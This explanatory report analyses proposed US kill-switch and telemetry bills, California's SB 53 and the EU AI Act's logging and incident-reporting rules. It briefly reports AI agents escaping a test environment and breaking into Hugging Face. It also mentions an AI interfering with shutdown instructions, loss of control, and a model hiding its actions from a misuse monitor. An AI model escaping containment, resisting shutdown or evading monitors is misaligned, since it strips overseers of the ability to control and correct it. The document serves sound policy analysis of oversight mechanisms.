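# Mandatory Telemetry and Remote Kill Switches in Proposed AI Regulation: What They Would Require and Whom They Would Burden

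## What telemetry and a kill switch mean for an AI system

Telemetry is data that a running system records about its own operation and keeps or sends elsewhere. For an AI system, it can cover user requests, the system's actions, its errors and its hardware use. A kill switch is any maintained ability to stop the system. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that American lawmakers have in mind a company disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. How much a law on either subject can do depends on where the AI model runs and which of several duties the law imposes, and neither is clear from the terms "telemetry" and "kill switch" alone.

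Legislatures took up the subject after some years of voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to stop scaling up its models or to hold back new ones if its safeguards fell behind the technology's capabilities. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders counts this among several pledges that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta had their own incidents within weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November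 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Weights, inference and agents

A current AI model is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

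A finished AI model is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run it. Engineers call running the model inference. The computer takes a request, performs a calculation using the stored weights, and returns an answer. A model does nothing when it isn't performing inference, so stopping inference is the most literal way to switch it off, though the file survives and somebody can start the model again later.

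A model is usually only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction has some practical importance here because a company can often remove one part, such as web access, and leave the rest working.

The systems that alarmed legislators in 2026 were AI agents. An agent pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer. Software around the model passes each output to the right tool and feeds the result back for the next step, so every step needs another round of inference. Whoever controls the inference can therefore halt an agent by refusing its next request, even if the agent's own software is running in another country. But this does not recall an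 email the agent has already sent or stop an ordinary program it has started elsewhere. The machine that performs inference has records of the requests and replies, while the computer on which the agent acts has traces of what its commands did there.

### The three places a model can run

Most people use AI as a hosted model, which they reach over a network while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A phone app, for example, sends the user's words to those servers and displays the reply. Some hosted models accept requests only through such an app. Others also accept them from customers' own programs through an application programming interface (API), and some developers let customers train the model further through the API. In all these cases, the weights stay on the host's servers, so every request passes through a machine that the host controls.

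The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models open source, usually inaccurately, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, and that outsiders find it harder to monitor how people use the model.

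A model may run on its developer's servers, in a rented cloud, or on the user's own hardware, from a laptop to a company's server room. The cloud is more complicated because two kinds of customers rent it. A developer may offer its own closed model to the public from rented servers, in which case it still runs the service and can shut it down. But a firm with no connection to the developer may also download an open-weight model and run it in its own cloud account. The developer has no control over that copy, though the cloud company has some because it owns the machines.

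| Where the model runs | Who can see what it does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer, which can record requests, outputs, accounts and hardware use | The developer, for one user or for everyone |
| A rented cloud | Whoever runs the model there; the cloud company can see at least the account and how much hardware it uses | Whoever runs the model there; the cloud company, by suspending the account or the machines |
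| The user's own machine (private hardware) | The user, and nobody else unless software on the machine sends data out | The user |

The middle row of the table lists only the information a cloud company needs for billing, because how much more it can see of the work on a rented machine varies with the contract and the technical arrangement. Suspending an account stops only one copy of the model, and a customer who has kept the weights can start it again with another provider or at home.

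A hosted model can also move to the bottom row if somebody steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Lieu does not dispute that the bottom row is a problem for his bill. In an August 6, 2026 interview, he said the bill as then written would not affect open-weight models, because once a company has released one "they can change whatever it is they want with those models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

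### Four duties that go by one name

In the same interview Lieu argued that if a finished model turns out to carry a catastrophic risk, its developer must be able to shut it down, "or the government has to have ability to shut it down". His bill would require companies to maintain that ability and let the government order them to use it, but it would not give the government the ability to shut down a model itself. In much of the public debate, people similarly conflate four duties that a legislature could impose separately: keeping logs, reporting incidents, maintaining a shutdown capability, and obeying a shutdown order.

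A log is stored telemetry. A logging duty sets what a company must record while its system runs and how long it must keep the record, whether or not anything goes wrong. It does not by itself require the company to send the record to anyone. Not every kill-switch bill contains such a duty. In the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text dated July 13, telemetry comes up only after the government has issued an order, when the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry. A shutdown under this text evidently does not mean deleting the model. The text does not prescribe what the company should record beforehand, and an instruction to preserve records has little value if there are none. Two other House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*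 (2026), it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines, which are weaker than a duty, on how organisations should track agents and monitor their actions.

Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which a system has failed, or someone has misused it, in a potentially harmful way. Under the July 13 text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days after becoming aware of it. The bill defines a set of dangerous events as covered incidents, including an AI system's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The reach of such a duty depends on how the law defines an incident and on whether the company becomes aware of one. A company that logs little may never learn that it has something to report.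 Logging and reporting are still distinct, because people write a report after an incident, and a company could keep excellent logs for years without having to file one. The sponsors' own summary, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, puts incident reports and the preservation of forensic records into a single item, which blurs this distinction.

A shutdown capability means that the company must always be able to stop its system, even if it never has cause to. The same rules from the Secretary would have to require that the company be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the technology down. The capability therefore covers both cutting off one abusive customer and closing a service that millions of people use. An inspector could check compliance even when nothing has gone wrong, by asking the company to show that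 its procedures work.

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to limit, suspend or stop a system, and the duty to obey arises only once an official issues one. The July 13 text leaves that decision to the Secretary, who "may" issue an order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That related power could presumably extend to a model that no customer has used yet.

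If a legislature grants the power to order a company to stop its AI system but doesn't require the company to be able to do so, the company may be unable to comply quickly, or at all. Requiring the capability without granting the power is workable, and leaves companies to decide when to stop their systems. Specialists outside Congress also treat record-keeping and stopping separately. In the companion report on agents to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), auditability is a principle of design and development, and interruptibility is a separate principle of operation and monitoring.

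### Occasional reports and continuous feeds

"Mandatory telemetry" is also ambiguous about when data must be sent. It may require a company to hand over information after an incident or when an inspector asks, or it may require the system to send data automatically and continuously as it runs. With an occasional report, the company chooses the wording and has days to do so. A continuous feed could reveal something the company has overlooked or would prefer not to describe, but it would also include the records of many users who have done nothing of interest to a regulator.

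Under the July 13 text of the AI Kill Switch Act, once a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the Secretary must verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is therefore one option for checking compliance with a specific order, and the text does not require a continuous feed.

The effect of a telemetry mandate would depend on where the data starts and who receives it. The developer of a hosted model already has the data on its own servers, so a mandate would decide whether the government receives a share. When a model runs on private hardware, no outsider has the data, so a mandate would first have to put software on the user's machine that sends records to the developer or the state. Bengio and colleagues write that one benefit of open-weight models is that people can run them on their own devices and avoid sending sensitive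 data to third parties. A compulsory feed of requests and outputs would remove that benefit.

### Who holds the switch

The remaining distinction is who decides to use the switch and who activates it. In the simplest arrangement, the company does both. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act takes this form. By his account, reported in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), developers would be responsible for activating the switch, not the federal government. On September 16, 2026, Senator Rand Paul's objection stopped Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill.

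Lieu and Moran's bill would let the government decide that a model must be stopped, but the company would do the stopping. Anadolu Agency points out that the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch under government control. For the state to have full control of a switch, officials would need that kind of access so they could stop a model without asking the company to do it.

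A company's engineers are likely to know best which services depend on a model and what will break when it stops, but the company also loses revenue for every hour of a shutdown, which gives it a reason to wait. A government order would only partly solve this problem because, as DW observes, even the Lieu–Moran scheme would rely on profit-driven private companies to cooperate. Direct state control would remove that reliance, but it would also open a permanent path into the developers' servers that an intruder could find and use.

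## The proposals and whom they would cover

Four federal proposals and a set of California recommendations deal with monitoring AI systems or keeping the means to stop them. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could go into final legislation, though some wanted a kill switch (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

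| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and let Homeland Security order them to use it | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. John Kennedy (R); Rep. Tom Kean Jr. (R) in the House | Would require developers to build in a kill switch | An objection stopped Kennedy's fast-track attempt on September 16; Kean introduced a House bill on September 24 |
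| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary restrict a model | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R) | Would direct a federal standards body to write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced in September |
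| California's recommendations | None; they are not a bill | Advice on the same subjects at state level | Dated November 2026; no legal force unless the state adopts them |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than any of these because it would forbid a class of AI systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one criterion for that class is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

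### The lame-duck session and the next Congress

After the November 3 election, Congress entered its lame-duck session, in which outgoing members can still pass laws until the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. A bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor must reintroduce it. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that his bill could pass in the lame-duck session, but Broadband Breakfast still listed a floor vote as an open question on November 26.

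Most of the session's effort on AI went into computer chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push, supported by the House leaders of both parties, to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. It reports movement on only one of the four proposals above, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting, change how the bill treats state laws, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She released a summary on November 19, but according to Broadband Breakfast, there was still no bill text a week later.

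The sponsors of H.R. 9917 will have more influence in January. Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, and Moran co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A kill-switch law in 2027 therefore needs either the president's consent or substantial Republican support.

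### The coverage test in H.R. 9917

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed test of whom it would bind. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, which appeared after the bill's introduction, gives the same thresholds and the same exemption as the July 13 text from the U.S. Congress. Under that text, a company is a covered entity if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI system is a "covered technology", meaning that its development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices.
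2. The company operates that system, or operates a larger system that incorporates it.
3. The company makes the technology available to a third party "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
4. The company and its affiliates took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company can meet these conditions without having developed the system. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of July 23, describes a duty on "developers of the most powerful AI systems", but the definition depends on operating a system and offering it to others. For example, a software company might build a popular office assistant on another firm's hosted model and sell access to it. The company would then be operating a system that incorporates the model. If the assistant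 brings in $500 million a year, the company appears to be a covered entity, even though it can switch off only its own product and not the underlying model. The bill would require the ability to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity". The word "of" might exclude a supplier's model, but the bill does not define the relationship.

The revenue condition could delay coverage of new models. It counts only revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each new model is a separate technology, a model released in January 2027 has no revenue from 2026, so its developer would have no duties for that model until 2028. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since a new model is the one its developer knows least about. The Secretary of Homeland Security could avoid the delay by treating successive models as one technology, though the text doesn't require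 it. Under either reading, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not be covered.

The July 13 text also contains no method for deciding how much revenue comes "from" a model that is only one part of a product. Revenue from a chatbot subscription is easy to attribute, but it is harder to decide what share of income to count when a company adds a model to a search engine funded by advertising, or to an office suite that customers were already paying for.

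The bill is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering systems that a company offers to third parties, which would leave out an unreleased model like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach. But the third-party condition is in the definition of a covered entity, and the definition of a covered technology mentions only computing power. A company that already qualifies because of its public products might therefore be required to have a shutdown capability for its unreleased models too. Both readings are plausible, and the difference matters because a laboratory's most capable model is often one it has not yet released.

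### How much computing $100 million buys

The $100 million threshold is based on what the computing would cost to rent, regardless of what the company paid, so a company that owns its chips would have to value their use as if it had rented them. The Secretary determines the market price, but the text does not specify which chip's price to use, or whether to use the price for a single hour or the lower rate that customers usually get for a long reservation.

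Engineers measure such work in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Dividing $100 million by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours at the threshold. Multiplying that number by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's useful operations per second gives the total number of useful operations. The table below assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That speed and the three prices are round numbers chosen for illustration.

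| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $1 | 100 million | 1.44 × 10²⁶ |

At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about three weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 in about seven months. Both fall within the range that Bengio and colleagues give for the first stage of training a leading model, so at this price the threshold would cover the largest training runs but not some of the smaller ones.

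As prices fall, a developer can do more computing without reaching the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, which is above the threshold. At $1 per chip-hour, the same model, with the same abilities, would cost about $69 million and fall below it. A faster chip at the same hourly rent has the same effect, because it also lowers the price of each operation.

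Whether an existing model could drop out of coverage in this way depends on which date's price counts as "prevailing." If the Secretary uses the price at the time of training, the model's status is fixed, but if the Secretary uses today's price, a company might be freed of its duties simply because cloud computing became cheaper. A threshold based on the number of operations would avoid this problem, but cheaper computing would bring ever smaller companies over it. A dollar threshold keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders, which makes sense if danger comes mainly from the newest and largest models, but not if a model of a given ability stays equally dangerous as it becomes cheap to make.

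The word "developed" is also ambiguous. Broadband Breakfast summarises the condition as the cost of training the system, but development can also include failed experiments and further training after the main run. The definition could determine whether a model built on someone else's published weights is covered. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took $150 million of computing to train, spends $2 million adapting it and sells the result. The system is a covered technology if the original developer's computing counts, but it is far below the threshold if only the company's does.

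### Definitions that change every year

The $100 million and $500 million thresholds are only initial figures. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, "shall update by rule" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The rules that would create the shutdown capability have the same 90-day deadline. If the department met both deadlines, the thresholds that Congress debated might be replaced before any company had to comply.

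The Secretary must consider whether the cost of compliance would unduly burden small businesses, which points towards narrower coverage. Another factor, which points towards wider coverage, is the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary must also weigh what the technology can do, how companies deploy it, "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available" and any other factor the Secretary considers relevant. The text sets no upper or lower limit on the new thresholds.

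The coverage provisions address open-weight models only in the factor concerning weights, which does not specify whether publishing a model's weights should count for or against coverage. A Secretary could widen the definition to include companies that publish weights, reasoning that this makes a model more dangerous because nobody can recall them. A Secretary could also leave those companies out because they cannot stop other people's copies. According to Ted Lieu's office, he did not rule out making open-weight models "part of the alert system" later.

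The Secretary's power to update the definitions each year is subject to one exemption. It covers any entity that operates a covered technology, or makes one available to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". Under the initial thresholds the exemption would do very little, since hardly any entity earns $500 million a year from a system it uses only non-commercially. If a later rule removed or sharply lowered the revenue condition, the exemption would still protect a student or a university laboratory.

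The exemption is loosely worded. It is unclear whether the non-commercial purpose must be the provider's or the user's, which matters for a company that gives a model away to promote its paid services. The exemption also refers to an entity that offers "a" covered technology for such purposes only. On a very literal reading, a company with one research-only model and one commercial model could claim that the first exempts it altogether. A court would probably reject that argument, but a few more words in the bill would rule it out.

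### Six actors under the test

The table shows the effect of the conditions using a single model. This example assumes that the computing used to develop the model cost well over $100 million at any plausible price, so only the conditions about the company are in doubt. The frontier laboratory in the first row keeps the weights private, while in the other rows they are available for download.

| Actor | Operates the model | Offers access to others | $500 million from it last year | Covered entity? |
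|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory selling access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if well established | Yes |
| Developer that hosts the model and publishes its weights | Yes | Yes | Depends on its hosted service | Yes, if its revenue is high enough |
| Publisher of downloads only | Perhaps, for its own use | Probably not in the bill's sense | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Cloud company hosting another developer's open model | Yes, if it runs the service itself | Yes, if it runs the service itself | Possibly | Unclear |
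| Hospital running the model in-house | Yes | Normally no | No | No |
| Hobbyist | Yes | No | No | No, and also exempt |

The bill is hardest to apply to a developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. The text does not exempt open-weight models, although Lieu said the bill would not affect them. A company with $500 million in revenue from its hosted service is a covered entity whether or not it also publishes the weights. It must then be able to "shut down such technology", but other people have downloaded the same model that runs on its servers. The company can easily comply if this duty covers only its own servers, but not if it covers every copy. Under the broader reading, a company could avoid the problem with its next model only by keeping the weights private. The narrower reading fits Lieu's statement and is surely more workable, but the bill would be clearer if it stated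 that limit.

It is unclear whether "other similar mechanism" covers a company that publishes its weights for download. A programmatic interface and a hosted service both keep the weights on the provider's machine, so by that comparison a download isn't similar. Someone could still argue that a website distributing the weights is a hosted service. The revenue condition would usually exclude the company anyway, because a company that gives its weights away and sells nothing earns little or no revenue from them.

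A cloud company that runs an open model itself and charges customers for each request operates the technology and offers access to it, regardless of who trained it. If the company only rents machines to a customer who installs the model, the customer is the operator, and it would be hard to argue that the cloud company makes the model available. The rental income might count as revenue "from" the model under a generous reading, but the company would still fail the other conditions. Even a cloud company that runs the models itself may not be covered, because it may offer dozens of open models that each earn less than $500 million, and the text does not require adding their revenue together.

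The hospital is not covered because its income comes from treating patients. A large hospital group may have billions of dollars in revenue and still earn nothing from the model that drafts its discharge letters. If it let patients question the model through a website, it would probably be offering access to third parties, but it would still lack the required revenue. If the Secretary later dropped the revenue condition by rule, the hospital would have to rely on the exemption, and it is debatable whether a hospital that bills its patients makes "non-commercial" use of a model. The hobbyist's use is more clearly non-commercial, as long as the hobby doesn't become a business.

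### Where the other bills draw the line

The FRONTIER Act would place duties on the developer and, as WLRN explains, would base its audits and assessments on the company's revenue and resources. According to Crowell & Moring, its emergency power would cover a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. A laboratory therefore could not escape an order by keeping the model to itself, a point that H.R. 9917 leaves uncertain. These details come from the version introduced in July, and Trahan's rewrite may change them.

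The Stop Rogue AI Act has a different audience. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, presents the bill as help for businesses and federal agencies that cannot tell which agents are running on their own networks. The hospital, which H.R. 9917 leaves out, could use the resulting standards. Gottheimer's office dates the bill to September 9, while ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* says it was introduced on September 15. In mid-September, WLRN listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not yet formally introduced.

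The AI Emergency Button Act appears to have the broadest reach. As Kennedy described it in the Senate, anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, so the bill's reach depends largely on what counts as "advanced". Kean's announcement of the House bill, which Targeted News Service carried, refers just as generally to a requirement for AI developers. Neither description includes a minimum cost or revenue. On Kennedy's account, a start-up that sold an advanced model to ten customers would have the same duty as the largest laboratory, while a company that gave its weights away might have none, because it sells nothing.

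Kennedy brought his bill to the Senate floor on September 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections. Kennedy therefore asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no senator objects. He argued that people must be able to shut down a system that becomes uncontrollable, which he said might happen through recursive self-improvement.

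According to Anews, Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and warned that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another congressional study could delay action.

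Paul's objection is strong against a bill whose scope depends on the word "advanced". A definition roughly like the one in H.R. 9917 could answer it, because a company that sells prescription software would almost never take in $500 million a year from a single AI model. His other example, a search company, is harder to dismiss, because a company that builds a large model into its search results operates a system that incorporates the model and offers it to the public as a hosted service. Whether H.R. 9917 would cover that company could depend on how much of its advertising revenue the Secretary attributes to the model.

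## What would have to be logged, kept and reported

The American proposals, California law and the European Union's AI Act differ widely on which records a covered company must create, how long it must keep them and when it must send them to a government. This is partly because "telemetry" can mean anything from a billing record to the full text of every conversation.

### The layers of telemetry in a hosted model

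Account and request records are the least detailed logs. For each request, the host can store the sender, network address, time, model version, and number of tokens the model read and wrote. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The host can use these records to bill customers and to detect a customer who opens 500 accounts in one night, but not to determine what that customer wanted.

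The next layer is the text that users or their software send to the model (the prompt) and the text it sends back (the output). With both, an investigator can see that somebody asked for help with a pathogen and how the model replied. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the host can store that too. The same files will include patients' diagnoses and companies' unpublished accounts.

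An agent's log also includes tool calls, which are instructions the model writes for other software, such as a command to open a web page or run a program. The log lists these calls in order, with any results returned. It is the best record of what the agent tried to do, but leaving it unsecured is dangerous because tool calls often contain passwords and access keys.

Hosts commonly run a smaller model or a set of rules over the traffic to look for misuse, and this monitor creates an alert when an exchange looks suspicious enough. Alerts are short and direct a reviewer to the few exchanges worth reading. But they cover only what the monitor can recognise, so a model that hid its actions from the monitor would trigger no alert.

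The last layer consists of physical readings of how busy each chip is, how much data moves between machines and how much electricity they draw. An operator can use these readings to tell that a large job is running, and often whether it is training or inference, without learning anything about the content. Chip readings could also expose a copy of a model that someone is secretly running inside the developer's own data centre, which would not appear in request records if it bypassed the normal service. Getting such readings from chips in private hands is a separate technical problem.

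### What H.R. 9917 would require

The July 13 text from the U.S. Congress has three provisions on records, none of which specifies a layer. They set a 15-day deadline for reporting a covered incident, require the company to preserve weights and telemetry "as soon as practicable" after an order, and have the department check that the company has complied.

The bill uses the word "telemetry" twice in its operative text but does not define it, though it does define "affiliate" and "red-teaming". A company could preserve only its request counts and chip readings and claim to have complied, while the department could equally argue that the term covers every stored prompt. The bill also sets no minimum period for keeping records before an order and does not require a continuous feed to the government. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including performance monitoring requirement was introduced*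 files the bill under "performance monitoring requirement", which overstates what it requires.

The bill would also let the Secretary subpoena testimony and documents, and it does not make this power conditional on a shutdown order. "Documents" presumably includes electronic logs. Nonpublic information that a company submits is exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws, so a journalist or competitor could not obtain it by request. But the bill does not limit how long the department may keep the information or which other agencies may see it.

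Because the bill sets no retention period, a company could delete records before the duty to preserve them begins. Suppose a company deletes its prompts and outputs after 30 days. An agent does something dangerous on day 0, the company finds out on day 20, files its report on day 35, the last permitted day, and receives a preservation order on day 40. The record of day 0 was deleted ten days earlier. A sensible company would suspend deletion on day 20, but the bill would not require this until the order arrived. The bill could fix this by starting the duty when the company becomes aware of the incident.

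Preserving the weights is easier. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. But to reproduce an incident, an investigator would also need the company's standing instructions to the model, the tools the company had connected to it and the settings of its monitor. It is unclear whether any of that counts as telemetry.

### Logging and retention in the EU AI Act

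The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws and proposals that combines a general duty to log a system's operation with a minimum period for keeping the logs. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is used for. It normally includes software that ranks job applicants but not a general chatbot.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system's performance once it is in use. The article does not require keeping transcripts. It specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

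Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Article 72 also requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This data goes to the provider, and regulators have no continuous access to it.

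Companies have more time to prepare for these duties than the original Act allowed. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 72 and the incident reports under Article 73 apply to the same systems, so they should have little practical effect before those dates.

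Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about a seventh of the computation that $100 million would buy at $2 per chip-hour. Article 55 therefore probably covers smaller models than H.R. 9917 would, but it does not specify what providers must log or how long they must keep the logs.

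### Deadlines for reporting an incident

| Law or proposal | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917, July 13 text | 15 days after becoming aware | Proposed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days after discovery | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours, on one reading | Under revision |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
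| California's November recommendations | 48 hours; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risk | No legal force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 if someone dies; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies with the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | In force |

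*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal that is also open to the public (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). They also file periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, restricts access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

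When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53's deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the codified text counts from discovery. If nobody notices an incident for four months, the developer has already missed the deadline under the first wording but still has 15 days to report under the second. H.R. 9917 also counts from awareness, so it would not set a deadline for discovering an incident.

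The definition of an incident matters at least as much. SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, calls this a high bar and reports that the governor's September 18 order sought to widen reporting to loss-of-control incidents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would already have done so at federal level. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), unauthorised access to weights and loss of control both count without any injury, and reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The 72-hour figure comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author, who claims no legal training, reads the bill as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out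 of its test environment, which seems a plausible reading of the July version.

Moran, the co-sponsor of H.R. 9917, has a separate bill that deals only with reporting. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a text dated June 23, would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS, they would have seven days to report certain dangerous incidents after discovering them, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours. If both of Moran's bills passed as written, a large company might have to report the same event to two departments, with deadlines eight days apart.

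California's recommendations would shorten the state's deadline for reporting incidents. The Governor of California promised expanded incident reporting in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) but didn't give a number of hours. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a proposed cut from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53's existing 24-hour rule covers an imminent risk to even one person's life, whereas state law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The new limit would presumably supplement the existing rule, since replacing it would weaken the law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect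 Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

A 48-hour deadline gets a report to officials while they may still be able to act on it, but the company will know less than it would later, because two days is little time to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did. Article 73 of the EU Act sensibly lets a company file an incomplete first report and complete it later. A short deadline without that option would encourage companies to report guesses, or to put off deciding that they had "discovered" anything.

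### Records at the agent's end

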